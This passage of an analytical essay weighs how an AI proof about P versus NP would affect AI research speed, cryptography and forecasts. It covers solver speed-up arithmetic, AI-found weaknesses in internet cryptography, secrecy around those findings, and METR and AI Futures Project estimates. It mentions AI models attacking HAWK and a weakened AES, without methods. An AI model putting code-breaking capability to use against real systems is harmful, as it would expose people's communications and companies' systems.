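Doubling the speed of training would take about 70 separate improvements of 1%. But each one helps immediately, whereas the new exponents would help only on matrices larger than anyone uses. An algorithm for NP problems would have to be fast on problems of ordinary size to affect AI research the way the 1% improvements do.

### The value of a free solver

Suppose that a fraction f of the time spent on AI research goes into searches that such an algorithm could complete instantly, and that everything else takes as long as before. A year's work then takes 1 − f years, so research runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. The last column of the table shows how much further the algorithm would speed up research if AI tools already did the searching ten times as fast as people did.

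| Share of original research time spent on search | Speed-up from a free solver | Speed-up if AI already searches ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.01 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.04 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 1.15 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.9 times |

Nobody has measured f, and it includes only searches in which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, such as arranging the parts of a chip or scheduling jobs in a data centre. Choosing the best design for a large model doesn't qualify, because the obvious way to check a design is to train the model. If a training run takes 10^25 operations, a formula that describes the run needs roughly 10^25 variables. Even a solver that took one step per variable would need about as long as the run itself.

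Companies would still have limited computing power and would still have to collect data, run experiments and choose which abilities a model should have.

Coding already shows how the remaining work limits the gain. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as between 2021 and 2024. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, puts the company's overall progress at only about twice its earlier rate. Some of the extra code was probably wordy or barely useful, and researchers also have to think, discuss results and wait for experiments.

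The formula could overestimate or underestimate the speedup. If engineers look for better kernels while a three-month training run is under way, doing the search instantly saves no calendar time. But a solver might help build AI systems that speed up the rest of the work, or find ways to train a model with much less computing. Leaving those effects aside, 30% seems a more plausible share than 60% for a company that spends much of its time waiting for training runs.

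### Fortnow's Optiland

Lance Fortnow argued in 2022 that people were heading toward a world he calls Optiland, in which AI delivers most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptography survives. In November 2026, he recalled an old joke that a proof of P = NP would win all seven Millennium prizes, because one could use it to solve the other six problems. AI systems have since solved two of those six without such a proof. Fortnow now thinks people are running out of practical problems that need P = NP, and asks what it would still add apart from breaking codes.

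The last column of the table suggests that an instant solver may not speed up AI research much. The better AI systems become at searching, the less time the solver would save. If search originally took up 60% of research time and AI already does it ten times as fast, an instant solver would speed up research by only another 15%.

A solver's guarantees, such as a proof that no better chip layout exists, could still be useful, though perhaps more for safety than for speeding up AI progress. But Fortnow expects P = NP to have a larger effect on progress.

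The other half of Optiland, the survival of cryptography, looked less certain within days. On 25 November, Aaronson had written that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were holding back major results on cryptography. Anthropic (2026) confirmed on 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed, and removing them requires changing the algorithm.

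These discoveries don't show that P = NP, since an encryption scheme can be weak even if 3-SAT is hard. They also don't show that Optiland is impossible. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect the new US post-quantum encryption standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong indication that encryption in general is not about to collapse. However, the companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot judge how much of today's cryptography is affected.

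A usable algorithm for NP problems would be far worse, because it would break the replacements as well. Anyone can quickly check whether a guessed key matches a public one, so finding the key is an NP problem under the new standards too. People could still use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and never reused, which no amount of computing can break. But to send a terabyte of data, the sender and receiver would first have to exchange a terabyte of key, perhaps on a disk carried by courier.

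AI could also cause this loss piece by piece without P = NP. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that this is the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because people are already replacing the old ones. He makes an exception for the case where AI solves all the hard problems, or where we turn out to live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt.

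In Minicrypt, strangers can't agree on a secret key in public, so shopping online or downloading a model from a company's website would have to be secured some other way. Optiland therefore depends on some public-key scheme surviving AI attacks. As far as the public knows, the post-quantum standards have survived, but people have been attacking them with models this capable for only a few months.

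### Broken encryption and its cost to AI work

In a comment on Fortnow's December post on the blog Computational Complexity, Gasarch warned that cryptography would be broken for a period after a proof of P = NP. He thought civilisation might enjoy the benefits Fortnow describes if it came through that period in good shape, but he had doubts that it would. The warning applies to a proof that gives a usable algorithm or soon leads to one.

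The disruption could cancel the gains for AI research. If the solver made research 1.4 times as fast, but only after a six-month halt while companies secured their systems, research would need another 15 months to catch up with where it would have been without the solver. If the solver made research 2.5 times as fast, catching up would take four months.

Six months may be optimistic, since Basu and Sabin report that many organisations don't know which cryptographic algorithms they use, and that upgrading can mean physically replacing equipment. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had planned. If P = NP with a usable algorithm, they would have no secure standards to move to.

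If encryption were broken, anyone who intercepted an AI company's network traffic might be able to steal its most valuable secrets, which are its models' weights and the methods used to train them. Attackers could also forge the digital signatures that show a software update is genuine, and so take control of the computers that train the models. Companies might respond by disconnecting those computers from the internet, which would slow their researchers down. Successful attacks would speed up the attackers' own AI work.

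Even the official warnings about the current weaknesses were hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US notices of 2 December. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. The agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a separate notice of its own. The discoveries might threaten a few sensitive systems but not most people, and companies have to decide how urgently to act without knowing the details.

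Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They have also tightened security around their most capable models and are strengthening the safeguards that stop models from helping to develop new attacks. These measures give defenders time, but they also keep out the people who quickly improved the results published in October. Shpilka could write out an algorithm for matrix multiplication within weeks because OpenAI had released its proof. A company that kept an algorithm for NP problems secret would have to improve it alone.

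A company that kept a usable algorithm secret could still prove that it had one. Outsiders could publish large formulas with solutions known only to them, and the company could return the solutions without revealing its method. Governments and rivals would then know that such an algorithm existed, and would probably start looking for it themselves.

Secrecy would not necessarily slow the company's own research. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Such a restriction affects customers and outside researchers, but the company's staff can still use the full model to build the next one. Basu and Sabin write that some leading AI researchers question whether companies should use certain future models internally. Limiting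 internal use would slow AI progress much more, because internal use is where AI now speeds up AI research the most.

### What a proof would indicate about AI

A proof of P ≠ NP by an AI system should raise expectations about AI somewhat. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers before 2028. If they think such a proof during 2027 is twice as likely in that case as otherwise, seeing one should raise their estimate to 67%. If they think it is only 1.2 times as likely, their estimate should rise to 55%. The smaller change seems more reasonable because AI has already proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, so people know it can solve famous problems.

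Forecasters also have more direct evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a company would rather have AI systems do its research without humans than have the best human team do it without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The table lists some of their methods.

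| What the method extrapolates | When AI could replace AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| A fuller model in which AI already speeds progress 1.7 times | February 2027 (median) |

None of these methods uses mathematical proofs. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracked when AI could replace human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) based that date on how much AI speeds up programmers' work and on AI companies' revenue. METR's report on Anthropic influenced the November forecast most. The forecast came out ten days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it did not take into account the year's most striking mathematical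 results.

METR's estimate comes from a combined score on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

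METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. By the earlier calculation, an instant solver would have to eliminate 41% of all research time to match that. If their figure is right, AI has already sped up AI research more than a usable algorithm for NP problems would if it eliminated 30% of research time.

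Outsiders can't fully check this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Public tests may not fill the gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

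The forecasters have also been wrong in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario *AI 2027*, and they later raised this figure to about 75%. Then in August, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They changed their forecast by a year or more within three months, so another large change would not be surprising.

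### Whether skill in mathematics carries over

A proof is stronger evidence of general AI progress if the ability behind it extends to work that no program can check. On 25 November, after the proof of the matrix exponent, Aaronson wrote that the past week felt like the start of an AI singularity, a period of runaway progress. He hoped it would be "merely" a singularity for hard mathematical problems.

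Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because Lean can check within minutes whether a proof is correct. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly said that AlphaEvolve is most helpful where a computer can measure progress clearly. In October, OpenAI could try about 4,000 problems at roughly three hours each. But if an AI experiment took a week on 1,000 chips, trying 4,000 ideas at the same time would need four million chips.

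The skill carries over to at least one neighbouring field, code-breaking. But success there is also easy to check, since an attack either recovers the key or does not. The same is true of making a kernel faster, because a program can test the kernel and time it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress also covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't directly measure how well AI chooses research questions.

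The research skill in the forecast's first method is more relevant here. In the fuller model, matching METR's estimate typically requires AI systems to have already had about as much of this skill as an average researcher by September 2026. That skill level comes from fitting the model to the observed speed-up, not from testing AI systems against researchers.

Models could also get better at both mathematics and AI research without either skill carrying over to the other, because developers train the same models for both. A new proof would then still be a sign of faster AI progress, but measuring AI research directly would be more useful.

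How an AI system proved P ≠ NP would therefore matter more than the fact that it did. If a company spent millions of dollars running thousands of agents on the problem, with mathematicians choosing the approach, the proof would mainly show what a large search can do when proofs can be checked perfectly. A system that chose the problem itself, invented the technique and finished in a few hours would be much stronger evidence that AI can direct its own research.

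A proof of P = NP by an AI system would be just as informative about the system's mathematical ability. If the proof came with a usable algorithm, both the algorithm and the system's ability would speed up AI research. Benchmark scores would rise for both reasons, so forecasters would have to avoid counting the same gain twice.
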